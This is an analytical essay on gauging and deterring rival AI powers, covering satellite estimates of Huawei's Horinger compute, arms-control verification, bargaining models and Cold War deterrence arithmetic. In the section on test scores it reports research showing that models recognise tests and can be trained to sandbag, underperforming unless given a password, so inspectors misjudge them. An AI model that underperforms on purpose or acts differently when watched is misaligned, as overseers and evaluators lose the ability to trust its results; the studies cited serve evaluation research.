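### Counting computers from orbit

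Data centres are the closest thing in AI to missile silos. They are buildings full of chips, and each can consume as much electricity as a town. Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's biggest at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips running there have the combined performance of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

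Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, which cooling equipment on the roof has to remove. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and identified the cooling units by type and size. From these they worked out how much heat each building could remove, and so how much power its computers could draw. They excluded one zone of the site because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The four remaining buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers.

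They then had to decide which of these buildings were running. In one image, coloured ghosts around the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning when the satellite took it, and in another there seemed to be water vapour above a tower. They judged that three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts between them. To estimate how many chips this power supported, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chip models it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about three-quarters of an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older model.

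Repeated satellite images also show how a site grows. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a dated log of the site, capacity rises from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI expects 141,000 by early 2028, because another building is under construction and such buildings take about two years to complete. Satellites can give warning of new data centres much as they once did of new missile silos.

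The estimate is still rough. Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000, almost a fourfold range. The American armed services disagreed by about as much over Soviet missiles in 1960, though they had far worse evidence than Cottier and Bye have.

Chip production is a second check, since a country cannot install chips that nobody has made. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance. They expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

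But neither method counts the computing power a country rents abroad. Chinese users will have remote access to foreign cloud computing equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is twelve times Horinger's capacity, and an analyst looking at satellite images would attribute it to the countries where the data centers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot learn how China is using compute without something like a "know your customer" rule, which requires sellers to identify their customers.

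### What satellites cannot see

A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or planning a cyberattack. A rival's effective compute for building frontier AI is roughly

E = N × s × a,

where N is the capacity of its chips, s is the share of that capacity it devotes to frontier models, and a is the efficiency of its algorithms. Satellites and sales figures give an estimate of N and say almost nothing about s or a.

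The terms an analyst cannot observe can easily matter more than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a laboratory secretly a year ahead on algorithms would get 2.8 times as much from the same chips. Suppose an analyst cannot tell whether a rival gives 10% or 80% of its compute to frontier models, or whether its algorithms are level or a year ahead. With Horinger's fourfold uncertainty about chips as well, the highest possible value of E is almost 90 times the lowest. Even with a perfect count of the chips, it would be 22 times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely to coincide, but the count of Soviet silos had no comparable uncertainty.

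Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, contrasts the detection of a superintelligent model with the discovery of the first Soviet atomic bomb. After the test in August 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, which gave Washington physical evidence within weeks. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it until they saw corroborating intelligence. A superintelligent model would release nothing for aircraft to collect. Rehman expects governments, perhaps even the one that owns the model, to recognise it slowly and in stages.

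Rivals can still learn about commercial AI in other ways. Companies advertise their best products, researchers change jobs, and anyone can download and examine an open-weight model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible for these commercial reasons. This is reasonable for models that a company wants to sell, but less so for a model that a company keeps to itself because it is more valuable for internal research than as a product, or one that a government has asked it not to announce.

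### Test scores as evidence of strength

If a rival's model is available, a government can test it. Rendall and colleagues warn that such assessments are imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour and often wrong. They cite a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues of 445 tests for language models, which found that test designers often failed to define the ability they meant to measure. Only about one in six of the tests used statistics to check whether one model had really beaten another.

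Military strength is especially hard to infer from a test score. A missile has the same range against any target, but a cyberattack's success depends on the defender's software, habits and luck. A model that solves every puzzle in a security test may still fail to get into a particular air-defence network, and even its owner may not know beforehand.

Models can also recognise tests, and may behave differently when they do. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed frontier models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked them which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

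A government could exploit this. Teun van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Inspectors who received such a model without the password would conclude that it was harmless. A country could also fake a poor missile test, but it would then learn less about its own missile. A government that hides a model's abilities loses almost nothing, because it can still use them with the password.

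The opposite error is to test a model without the tools its owner would give it. Search, code execution and a program that lets the model check and retry its work can all raise performance without changing the model's weights. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) compared many such additions and found that most improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An intelligence service that stole a rival's weights could still underestimate the system the rival had built around them.

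Even friendly testers with full use of a model struggle, as the width of METR's interval for the model released in February 2026 showed.

### The arms control "dead zone"

If rivals cannot measure one another's AI from outside, they might agree to let inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe use a theory with two variables to explain why this is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see much more before they can be sure that nobody is cheating.
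- Integration is how deeply the technology runs through a country's economy and armed forces. If it is everywhere, inspectors will learn many secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

An arms control agreement is worth having only if its benefits exceed the harm from what inspectors learn. That harm grows with the access inspectors need and the secrets that access exposes. Warships and combat aircraft look different from civilian ones, so inspectors need little access. Enriching uranium for a reactor looks much like enriching it for a bomb, but nuclear technology is a small part of a country's economy, so an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency can examine a power station closely and learn almost nothing about the army. AI is widespread, and its military and civilian uses look alike. To confirm that a logistics model is not also being used to plan a war, inspectors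 might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and place space systems and cyber capabilities there too.

Governments can sometimes move a technology out of the zone. In the 1960s the superpowers launched satellites and nuclear missiles from similar sites. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos in remote areas, while space rockets stayed on open pads. They did this to protect the missiles and to lift heavier cargoes into space, but it also let anyone with a satellite tell the two apart, which SALT depended on.

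Vaynman and Volpe want AI powers to create such differences on purpose. They propose a cartel of the leading states and companies, arguing that no single country controls the technology and that even a cartel of the United States and China would leave out too many capable players. Members would put cryptographic watermarks in military AI systems, build them on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and audit one another. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same standards to buy advanced military AI, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, makes buyers of civilian nuclear technology accept safeguards.

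They expect companies to join out of self-interest, because governments are rich customers and could buy only from members. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year.

A watermark, however, identifies only the systems whose owners chose to mark them. A government that wanted to cheat would run its war plans on an unmarked civilian model, and inspectors would again have to prove a negative, as the Americans had to in 1960. Vaynman and Volpe answer that audits and established habits would make cheating harder. They note that Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards. They also concede that a cartel is possible only if cheating brings a small or brief advantage, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its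 rivals. Many people want limits on AI because they doubt that second condition.

Another reply is that inspectors could check the compute without examining the models. Kreps suggests tracking chips, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, none of which requires reading a rival's code. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a more detailed scheme in which each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The owner would keep a log of the training run, and an inspector would pick a few chips and check that their fingerprints matched the log. A large secret training run would leave fingerprints that matched no declared run. Rendall and colleagues add that AGI might help to monitor agreements.

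Checks of this kind could support a limit on the size of training runs or on the total number of chips. They would not support a ban on military uses, because inspectors cannot tell from a model's fingerprint what its owner will ask it to do. SALT also relied on a stand-in, limiting launchers instead of the warheads that would do the damage. But engineers could work out how many warheads a given missile could carry at most, and that number changed slowly. The capability that developers can get from a given amount of compute increases every few months, so a limit on compute would need constant revision, using information about algorithms that rivals would be reluctant to share.

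### Does ignorance make war more likely?

Fearon's 1995 article, which described the commitment problem, also shows how private information can cause a war. Suppose country A is bargaining with country B over something worth 1, and war would cost each 0.1. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. Only B knows whether it is weak or strong.

A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so it will accept any demand up to 0.8. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will accept demands only up to 0.5. If A demands 0.5, it gets 0.5 for certain. If A demands 0.8, it gets 0.8 from a weak B but has to fight a strong one, for an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Let q be the probability that B is strong. Demanding 0.8 then gives A an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.5q, which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. A would therefore accept a risk of war of up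 to 60 per cent.

More generally, A gambles if

q < d / (d + c),

where d is the difference between its chances of winning in the two cases and c is the combined cost of war to both countries. If better intelligence narrowed d from 0.3 to 0.05, A would gamble only when q was below 0.2.

A country cannot convince its rival that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak country would say the same, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev in 1959. A strong country may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. This is a particular problem in cyber warfare, because a country that reveals an unknown flaw in its rival's software shows the rival what to repair. One side might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and both could then expect to win.

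Kreps argues for a faster race because of the same worry. She compares the ambiguous period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, a time of deep uncertainty and crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes that rivals can follow one another's progress through published tests, visible compute and company disclosures. AGI might then help prevent crises by simulating how each side would interpret the other's moves.

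The weak step in this argument is treating uncertainty as a reason to speed up. Faster progress shortens the ambiguous period but also makes every estimate go out of date sooner. Time horizons are doubling every four to seven months, so a six-month-old estimate understates a rival's time horizon by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. The ambiguity may also continue after AGI arrives, if Rehman is right that nobody will recognise the moment. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes in the next few years, as many forecasters now expect, there will be little waiting period to shorten.

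Kreps's history is also open to challenge. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came a year after American analysts had settled the count of Soviet ICBMs. By then Washington knew it was far ahead, and Moscow knew that Washington knew. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for a weakness he could no longer hide. Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for haste, but openness can still leave the weaker side feeling exposed. She also acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage.

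Doubt about a rival's forces can also hold an attacker back. Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) considers a world where AI helps deceivers more than it helps those trying to see through them. Geist argues that the consequences of widespread deception are far from obvious, although Western strategists have usually assumed that stability requires each side to see the other's forces clearly. Such deception might include fake objects inserted into satellite images and underwater drones that imitate missile submarines, according to the Modern War Institute article. A commander who cannot tell the real submarines from the imitations has less reason to strike first. But Rehman also expects the same confusion to encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying.

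Fearon's inequality helps show when each effect will dominate. Raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3 for each country lowers the limit on q from 0.6 to one-third, so A must be much surer that B is weak before it gambles. When a wrong guess could mean nuclear retaliation, ignorance is mostly a reason for caution. The officials who believed in the missile gap, for example, responded by building missiles. A government that thought it could secretly sabotage a rival's data centre would have much less to lose from a wrong guess, so its ignorance would give it less reason to hold back.

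## How did a small arsenal deter a large one, and could a small AI force do the same?

A small nuclear force can deter a much larger one because the first few warheads to land would do much of the damage that thousands could. By the mid-1970s American analysts doubted that either superpower could destroy every Chinese missile before launch, and a single survivor might have destroyed a city. China did not have that protection in 1969, when the Soviet Union was threatening it. A small AI force may never give a country that protection, because what its AI can achieve depends heavily on how good its rival's AI is.

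### How much damage was enough?

Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to work out how large a force deterrence needed. In a secret memorandum of late 1964, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he defined assured destruction as the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China as viable societies even after a surprise attack on American forces. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much damage that required, but he thought it reasonable to assume that killing about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough.

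McNamara later relaxed the standard to 20–25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, described it as his judgement, which the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book.

The 1964 memorandum includes estimates of what one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities, given how few fallout shelters the country had at the time.

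| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% |

The first 100 warheads would kill an average of 250,000 people each, and the last 400 about 22,500 each, because the attacker would run out of large cities. The 100 largest Soviet cities held 64 per cent of the country's industry, and the next 100 held only another 9 per cent. After about 850 warheads, the attacker would be hitting towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

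Such a calculation is possible because cities are a stable set of fixed and vulnerable targets, as Leitenberg (2026) points out. A country's cities are no harder to destroy if it builds more missiles of its own. It can try to shoot down incoming warheads, but McNamara expected that the Soviet Union could cancel out any American defence by adding missiles, at substantially lower cost.

The estimates count only warheads that reach their targets. McNamara thought the United States would need 540 launchers to threaten about 150 Soviet cities with Minuteman missiles alone. His estimate rose to 950 if the Soviet Union defended 15 of those cities and fired 300 missiles at the Minuteman force first.

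Politics also influenced how many missiles the United States bought. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* reports that William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, described assured destruction as mainly a device to fend off the Air Force. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* records that Admiral Arleigh Burke, who commanded the Navy until 1961, believed 232 warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union. The American standard therefore reflected what one government was willing to pay for more than the minimum needed to deter an enemy.

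### China's vulnerable force

China fell far short of McNamara's standard. According to Fravel and Medeiros's *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), its force was small and vulnerable to a first strike for more than three decades after its first nuclear test in 1964. Crews kept most of the missiles in caves and had to roll them out, stand them up and fill them with liquid fuel before firing. The bombers stood in the open and were seldom on alert. China's one missile submarine, launched in the 1980s, never went on a combat patrol. China had no radar or satellite system to warn of incoming missiles, and a first strike could have disabled the radios that carried orders to its forces.

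China's arsenal stayed small partly because Mao Zedong and his successor Deng Xiaoping wanted nuclear weapons only to prevent nuclear attack and resist coercion, and thought a few would be enough. The other reason was political turmoil. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign from 1966 to 1976 against supposed enemies within the state, rival factions fought for control of the missile industry. In July 1967 the government appointed a general, Xiang Shouzhi, to command the new missile force, but his opponents denounced him 43 days later, before he had heard of the appointment.

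The Chinese scholar Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, argues that a small nuclear force can deter through first-strike uncertainty, the attacker's doubt that it can destroy every enemy nuclear weapon before any is used. A defender can create this doubt by hiding its missiles, moving them around, or placing them behind mountains that block a direct hit. China did all of these to some extent. Wu also cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which American and allied forces made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles with no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. He warns that the United States watches China's missiles much more closely than it watched Iraq's.

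Wu then uses memoirs and intelligence estimates to date the point at which governments began to believe in the Chinese deterrent.

- Around 1970, nobody did. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger told a White House meeting that the United States had some ability to disarm China, though none to disarm the Soviet Union.
- In 1974, American intelligence concluded that China had a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. China had by then deployed about 25 DF-3s, mobile missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres that took some four hours to prepare for launch.
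- In 1984, China's missile force went on combat duty, and Chinese leaders began to speak of being able to strike back. Until the late 1970s its troops had not been able to launch a missile without help from outside technicians.

For about ten years, foreign governments had more faith in China's missiles than China's own leaders did. Analysts could see that the missiles were in place but not whether they would work, so they assumed they would. Wu thinks this gap helped keep the peace, because each side overestimated what the other could do.

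His evidence is weaker for the Soviet Union than for the United States. He has no internal Soviet estimates, so he infers the Soviet view from a Russian colonel's 1994 article and from the similarity of the two superpowers' intelligence. The 1974 American estimate also concerned retaliation against Soviet territory. China had no missile that could reach the continental United States until 1981. By then China and the United States were on good terms, so this kind of deterrence mattered mainly between China and the Soviet Union.

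### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose that a country has n missiles and that an attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − pⁿ.

| Missiles | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 110 | over 99.9% | 67% |

The rows correspond roughly to real Chinese forces. China had four DF-5s, the missiles that could reach the United States, in the early 1990s and about twenty later that decade. In the mid-1980s, the United States estimated that China had 110 DF-3s.

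If a country has twenty missiles and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives. Raising the chance of destroying each missile to 99 per cent cuts that risk to 18 per cent. Some survivors may fail to launch or miss. If each survivor has only an even chance of working, the attacker's risk of being hit in the first case is 64 per cent.

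The risk of retaliation an attacker can accept depends on the stakes. If it would gain G from an attack and lose D from retaliation, its expected loss exceeds its gain when the probability of retaliation is greater than G/D. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians. By this reasoning, he was right if they would lose more than twenty times what they hoped to win. To have only a 5 per cent chance that any of twenty missiles survives, an attacker would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one.

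This result depends heavily on the assumption that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose again that each missile has a 90 per cent chance of destruction, but that they all survive or perish together, depending on whether the attacker has found a list of their hiding places. The chance that any survive is then 10 per cent, even if the country has 200 missiles. In an intermediate case, the attacker has an even chance of obtaining the list and destroying every missile, and without it destroys each one with probability 0.9. The chance of a survivor is then 0.5 × 0.88, or 44 per cent, and extra missiles can never raise it above 50 per cent.

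China's force had several weaknesses of this kind. Its missiles could fire only from sites surveyed in advance, so an enemy that found the sites could stop missiles it had not found. Each DF-21, a later mobile missile, travelled with six service vehicles, and anyone who learned to recognise one convoy could recognise the others. Until the early 1980s, hiding the missiles also made little difference for about half of each year, because the whole force was unable to operate them while recruits learned the work of experienced soldiers who had gone home.

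These common weaknesses help explain why experts disagree about the same arsenal. In Wu's summary, the political scientist Avery Goldstein believes that even a weak force creates enough doubt to deter, while Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the United States could disarm China and use that power to coerce it. Wu considers Goldstein too optimistic, because some doubt may not be enough to deter, and accuses Lieber and Press of assuming perfect American intelligence. The two sides may also have different missiles in mind. The twenty or so Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States in the 1990s were in fixed silos, while most of those that could reach Soviet targets in the 1980s were mobile. Goldstein's view is easier to defend for the mobile missiles, which were the ones that mattered in the Cold War triangle.

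### The attacks that did not happen

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes many of the declassified papers. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent McNamara a study of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to a nuclear attack on weapons facilities. The Chiefs thought joint action with Moscow would work best, and saw no guarantee that force would succeed.

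In July President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, but doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men that far without the Chinese shooting them down.

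Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote the most careful analysis in the spring of 1964. He warned that American intelligence might not know of every facility, that China could rebuild in perhaps four or five years, and that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. He also expected a nuclear-armed China to behave cautiously. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, but agreed to approach Moscow about acting together. When Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

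The test showed that Robert Johnson had been right to worry about the targets. American analysts had expected the first bomb to use plutonium, which they thought came from a reactor at Baotou. The debris instead contained uranium, which had come from a plant at Lanzhou that they believed was incomplete. A raid on Baotou alone would not have affected the bomb's uranium supply.

Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was. Burr and Richelson read his instruction to Harriman as an opening for joint action that might include force, while Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had nothing specific in mind. A covert-action study that the Joint Chiefs discussed in November 1963 might help settle the matter, but no copy is available. The Americans held back because they could not be sure of success, would gain only a few years, and would risk a wider war if they acted without Soviet help. Fear of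 Chinese nuclear weapons did not restrain them, since China had none yet.

In 1969 the Soviet Union was the more likely attacker, and China had nuclear weapons. On 18 August, five months after the first border clash, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. Later that month American intelligence noticed that Soviet air forces in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign of preparation for an attack. A *Pravda* editorial on 28 August warned that a war with China would involve lethal modern weapons. In September Victor Louis, a journalist with links to the KGB, suggested in a London newspaper that the Soviet Union might attack Chinese nuclear sites. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2001) show that some American officials took the possibility of an attack seriously.

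The Chinese leadership took it seriously. Most of its senior members left Beijing, and on 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all Chinese forces, including the nuclear ones, on alert.

Historians dispute whether Moscow meant to attack China or only to frighten it into negotiating. The evidence that Soviet leaders discussed a nuclear attack comes largely from Arkady Shevchenko, a diplomat who later defected. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had called for the unrestricted use of nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* says only that Soviet leaders "reportedly" considered an attack. In an account carried by History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian*, Liu Chenshan asserts that Moscow backed down only after Washington told it that an attack would start a third world war. One historian's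 articles are limited evidence for such a large claim. In public, American officials gave a much milder warning, saying that they would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a major war.

Wu does not think Chinese nuclear weapons prevented a Soviet attack. A former Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Moscow did not fear the weapons at the time. Shevchenko wrote that Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior Soviet commander, told him in 1970 that a large nuclear attack would mean world war, and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Premier Zhou Enlai also relied on the prospect of a long war. When he told his Soviet counterpart that China would resist an attack "to the end", he did not mention nuclear retaliation.

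The weapons may have contributed a little. A Chinese bomber could in theory have reached Moscow on a one-way flight, and a few missiles could hit cities in the Soviet Far East. But the crisis is poor evidence that a small force deters, because China had about fifty warheads and the Soviet Union threatened it anyway. Deterrence by a small force probably explains some of the peace between the two countries from the mid-1970s, but very little of it in the most dangerous year.

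### Could a country have enough AI?

A force is enough if it would still deter rivals that kept improving their forces after its owner stopped. Chinese missiles came close to meeting this standard in one respect. The Soviet stockpile more than tripled between 1970 and 1989, but a Chinese warhead that reached Moscow would have done as much damage in 1989 as in 1970.

A small arsenal's missiles had to survive an attack before they could do any damage, and their chances depended on the attacker's satellites, spies and accuracy. But the attacker's progress could reduce only the number of warheads that arrived, and even a few would have been terrible. China has improved its ability to retaliate since the 1990s, and by 2025 outside estimates put its stockpile at about 600 warheads.

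With AI, a rival's progress may reduce both. The damage a nuclear warhead does depends on the warhead and the city, while many of the advantages AI provides depend on how good the rival's AI is. A chess program that could beat every human player twenty years ago would lose almost every game to a good program today, although it plays as well as it ever did. If AI powers compete by finding flaws in one another's networks, controlling drones or predicting one another's plans, the weaker system may also win nothing.

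Economists describe contests like this with a formula in which a side of strength x, facing a rival of strength y, wins with probability

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ).

The exponent m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Only the ratio of x to y matters, so doubling both changes nothing, and no value of x is enough by itself. Suppose strength doubles every four months and the leader is seven months ahead, which makes it 3.4 times as strong as the follower. The follower then wins 23 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 2.6 per cent if m is 3. Nobody has measured m for AI, and it surely differs between kinds of conflict.

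Three possible exceptions deserve a closer look: retaliation through computer networks, defences that a cleverer attacker cannot break, and rapid copying.

#### Cyber retaliation

A weaker AI power could threaten to shut down its rival's electricity, banks or hospitals. It would not need every attack to succeed. If it made twenty independent attempts, each with a 2.6 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be about 40 per cent. Many of the targets are also badly defended, and a leading laboratory's advanced model does not protect a hospital that never updates its software. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread to some 200,000 computers, mostly because their owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

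An attacker can also break into networks ahead of time and wait. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. This access is like a hidden missile, because a government that finds several intrusions cannot know whether it has found them all. It might also overestimate what the intruders could do, much as foreign analysts assumed that all of China's missiles worked.

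The assumption that attacks succeed or fail independently is even weaker for cyberattacks than it was for missiles. Twenty attacks that use the same flaw all fail once the defender repairs it, and a defender with a stronger AI could search for such flaws across a whole country's software. Hidden access can also disappear by accident when somebody replaces an old machine, and the intruder cannot test it thoroughly without risking discovery.

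Cyberattacks have also done much less damage so far than a nuclear strike would. Hackers who attacked Ukraine's power companies in December 2015 cut off more than 200,000 customers for a few hours. The American government estimated that NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack of the 2010s, cost $10 billion worldwide. McNamara's first 100 warheads would have killed 25 million people. If the harm from retaliation would be only twice the attacker's gain, retaliation has to be more than 50 per cent likely to deter the attack. If the harm would be less than the gain, even certain retaliation will not deter it. A government that expected lasting dominance might therefore accept a long power cut.

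AI could make cyberattacks far more destructive than any yet seen. It might also help a weaker country build a physical weapon, such as an engineered pathogen, whose harm depends less on who has the better model. But a disease would spread to neutral countries and to the country that released it, which makes the threat hard to believe. The deterrent would also be the pathogen itself, not the AI that helped build it. A country whose nuclear weapons would probably survive an attack already has a more believable threat and does not need its AI to provide another.

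#### Good enough for defence

A country might not need to hurt its rival if it could make the rival's attacks fail. Some computer security defences do not weaken as the attacker becomes cleverer. Programmers can prove mathematically that a piece of software does exactly what its specification requires, and a correct proof has no counterexamples to find. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. An American military research programme later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and professional hackers who already had access to one of the helicopter's less critical computers could not take over the flight controls.

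Provably correct software is the best candidate for "enough". A follower whose AI could rewrite its important software and prove it correct would gain security that lasted even if the leader's AI became ten times better. Computers can also check proofs, and AI models have improved fastest at work that computers can check.

But a proof covers only what someone thought to describe. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, extracted secrets from error-free programs by measuring how long processors took to do certain things. An attacker can also bribe an employee, tamper with a chip before delivery, or imitate a minister's voice on the telephone. Most encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and a stronger AI might find a shortcut. The case is weaker still outside computing. An air defence that stops today's drones may fail against more and better ones, so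 its owner must keep improving it.

A small AI force could therefore be sufficient for defence, but only against some threats. It might protect a power grid or a military command network from intrusion but leave the country exposed to a rival with better weapons, a faster-growing economy or a better understanding of its politics.

#### The quick follower

A country could also accept being behind but try never to be behind for long. If it can copy each new model within months, by research or theft, the leader has little time to exploit its advantage.

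Slow procurement does not shorten that time. Suppose the leader needs three years to turn a new model into a new weapon, and the follower gets the same model seven months later and builds at the same speed. The leader then has the weapon seven months before the follower, and the gap would be longer if the follower had fewer factories or less compute. Slow building does give the follower warning, but the follower is safe only if seven months is too short for the leader to do something irreversible. That may well be true of a new aircraft, because a country needs many of them before it can win a war, but it is less obvious for software that can attack thousands of networks in one night.

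The follower also has to copy every generation of the leader's models in time. When China had twenty missiles, it needed only one to survive, so its odds could be good even if each missile was likely to be destroyed. By contrast, a follower with a 90 per cent chance of copying each generation in time has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of keeping up for five generations in a row, and a 35 per cent chance for ten. If the leader discovers how the follower has been stealing its models and fixes the security flaw, all later attempts become harder.

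## What would deter AI powers from attacking each other?

Nuclear weapons would still deter an open attack on any AI power that has them, because even an extremely capable AI would struggle to guarantee that no missile would be fired in return. They offer less protection against the sabotage of an AI project, and none to a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want each power to deter its rivals from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might bring it. Critics think such threats would either fail to stop the project or risk the war they are supposed to prevent.

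### Why retaliation is hard to escape

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a country can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet invading it would be extremely dangerous. Before 1945, a country that weak could have held off a great power only with help from another.

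Fearon's argument has four steps.

1. To attack a nuclear power safely, a country must either destroy its weapons first or stop nearly everything it launches.
2. Both tasks require a huge number of things to go right together, and nobody can rehearse either of them realistically.
3. The intended victim can make both tasks harder, even if it has no AGI.
4. The attacker therefore can't be confident of escaping retaliation, however good its AI is.

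The more steps a disarming strike has, the more reliable each step must be. Suppose that a strike has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step is 99.9 per cent reliable, the strike has a 37 per cent chance of working. If each is 99.99 per cent reliable, the chance is 90 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that a single step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A real planner would add back-ups, so these are not the odds of a real strike, but they show how much depends on reliabilities that nobody can measure. Simulation would help only if its assumptions were right, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether an AI's forecasts of such an event were good or badly misleading.

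The victim also has many ways to respond. It can keep bombers in the air, build decoys and move its mobile missiles at random. If a general chooses a plan by privately tossing a coin, no one can predict the choice. If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon takes from Andrew Lim. A country facing excellent missile defences could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

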